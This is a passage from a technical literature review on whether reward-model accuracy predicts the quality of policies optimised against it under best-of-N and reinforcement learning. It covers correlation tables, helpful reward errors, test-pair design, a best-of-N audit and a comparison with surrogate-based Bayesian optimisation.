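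Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, and compared 113 reward models' scores on it with their best-of-16 results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used reinforcement learning to train four small language models against 13 reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognise individual users' preferences, and *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons.

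| Source | Search | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.61 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-N | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

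(The figures from Malik and colleagues and from *R-Align* are ordinary correlations, and the others are rank correlations.)

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well in the two larger comparisons and reinforcement learning results less well. Theory offers a reason, which is that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one under reinforcement learning.

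Shang and colleagues explain how an error can help. In their simplified setting, training raises a response's log-weight at a rate of

π(y) · [r(y) − the policy's average reward].

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and every other response has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the mediocre response's weight grows 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can settle on the mediocre response and stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 prevents this, even though it is less accurate.

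They therefore propose a measure that ignores a misranking if the worse response scores below the policy's average, since training will make such a response less likely anyway. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. Surrogate theory has no counterpart to these helpful errors, because they arise from how training changes a policy, not from which response has the highest score.

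Correlations also depend on how much the reward models differ. When Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores identified the poor ones, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good policies. In *R-Align*, accuracy on one benchmark varied only from 73% to 76%, so there was little variation to correlate with the results. A score that also checked the reward models' reasons correlated at 0.95 with the results on the same benchmark.

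Malik and colleagues found that some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results in PPO because they had started from a different base model than the policy. No general benchmark score would reveal this failure, which is a practical form of the mismatch problem. They advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself.

The choice of test pairs can matter even more. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 test designs for 14 reward models on maths problems. They measured over-optimisation as the area between the proxy and true curves under best-of-N, divided by the area under the true curve. When the test paired human solutions with answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, accuracy explained 1% to 3% of the variation in over-optimisation.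 When the test used three correct and three incorrect responses from various models, accuracy explained up to 94%.

One reason is that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass the first test by preferring short answers. The 94% is probably somewhat too high, since it comes from the best of 16 designs, judged on only 14 reward models. The designs that tracked over-optimisation most closely did not always predict PPO results best. A good test is still valuable, because measuring over-optimisation directly took more than 500,000 responses per reward model.

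### An audit for best-of-N

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a close counterpart of the selection-aware audit. For N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking nearly half the time, so they check the top directly:

1. Rank a pool of responses to each prompt by reward.
2. On half of the data, compare how often the top-ranked responses are correct with the average for all responses.
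3. If the top-ranked ones are correct less often, limit N to the value that worked best on that half.
4. Test the limit on the other half.

As N grows, the true value under best-of-N provably cannot change direction more often than it does along the ranking. So if correctness never falls towards the top of the ranking, increasing N does no harm.

One reward model shows what the check can detect. On a set of maths problems, the 1% of responses it scored highest were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average, and accuracy peaked at N = 64. When it scored the answers without the questions, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell six points by N = 256. Accuracy no longer declined significantly when the question was masked but the usual format was kept, so the unusual format probably contributed more to the decline than the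 missing information did.

Gui and colleagues then applied the audit to public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures at the top were rare, and all were in code generation. The audit reliably predicted where a limit on N would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. This counts against dismissing accuracy altogether, at least for searches of up to 32 responses. A larger search could still fail because of errors nearer the top of the ranking.

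### The same objective with and without measurements

The most direct evidence would come from running both kinds of search on one objective. Ma and Zhao did part of this in their gradient-boosting task, where they trained a surrogate on only the worse half of the designs and used it in two ways. In the first, they measured its proposals and recommended only measured designs. The surrogate wasted measurements and did worse than random proposals for most of the run, but the recommended designs still had the values claimed for them. In the second, they trusted the surrogate without measuring. It predicted a value of 0.43 for its chosen design, but the true value was 0.34, which fell short of the best design by 38% of the full range of values.

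This experiment involved no language model, preference labels or reinforcement learning. None of the reward-model studies above includes Bayesian optimisation on the same objective, so the comparison between the two fields still relies on separate experiments with different data and searches.

A direct test could compare two searches on maths problems with known answers, giving each the same number of labels. In the first, researchers would use all the labels to train a reward model before the search began. In the second, they would label selected responses in batches during the search and refit the model after each batch. Varying the search effort in both would show whether harder optimisation lowers the true value only when no new labels are collected during the search.
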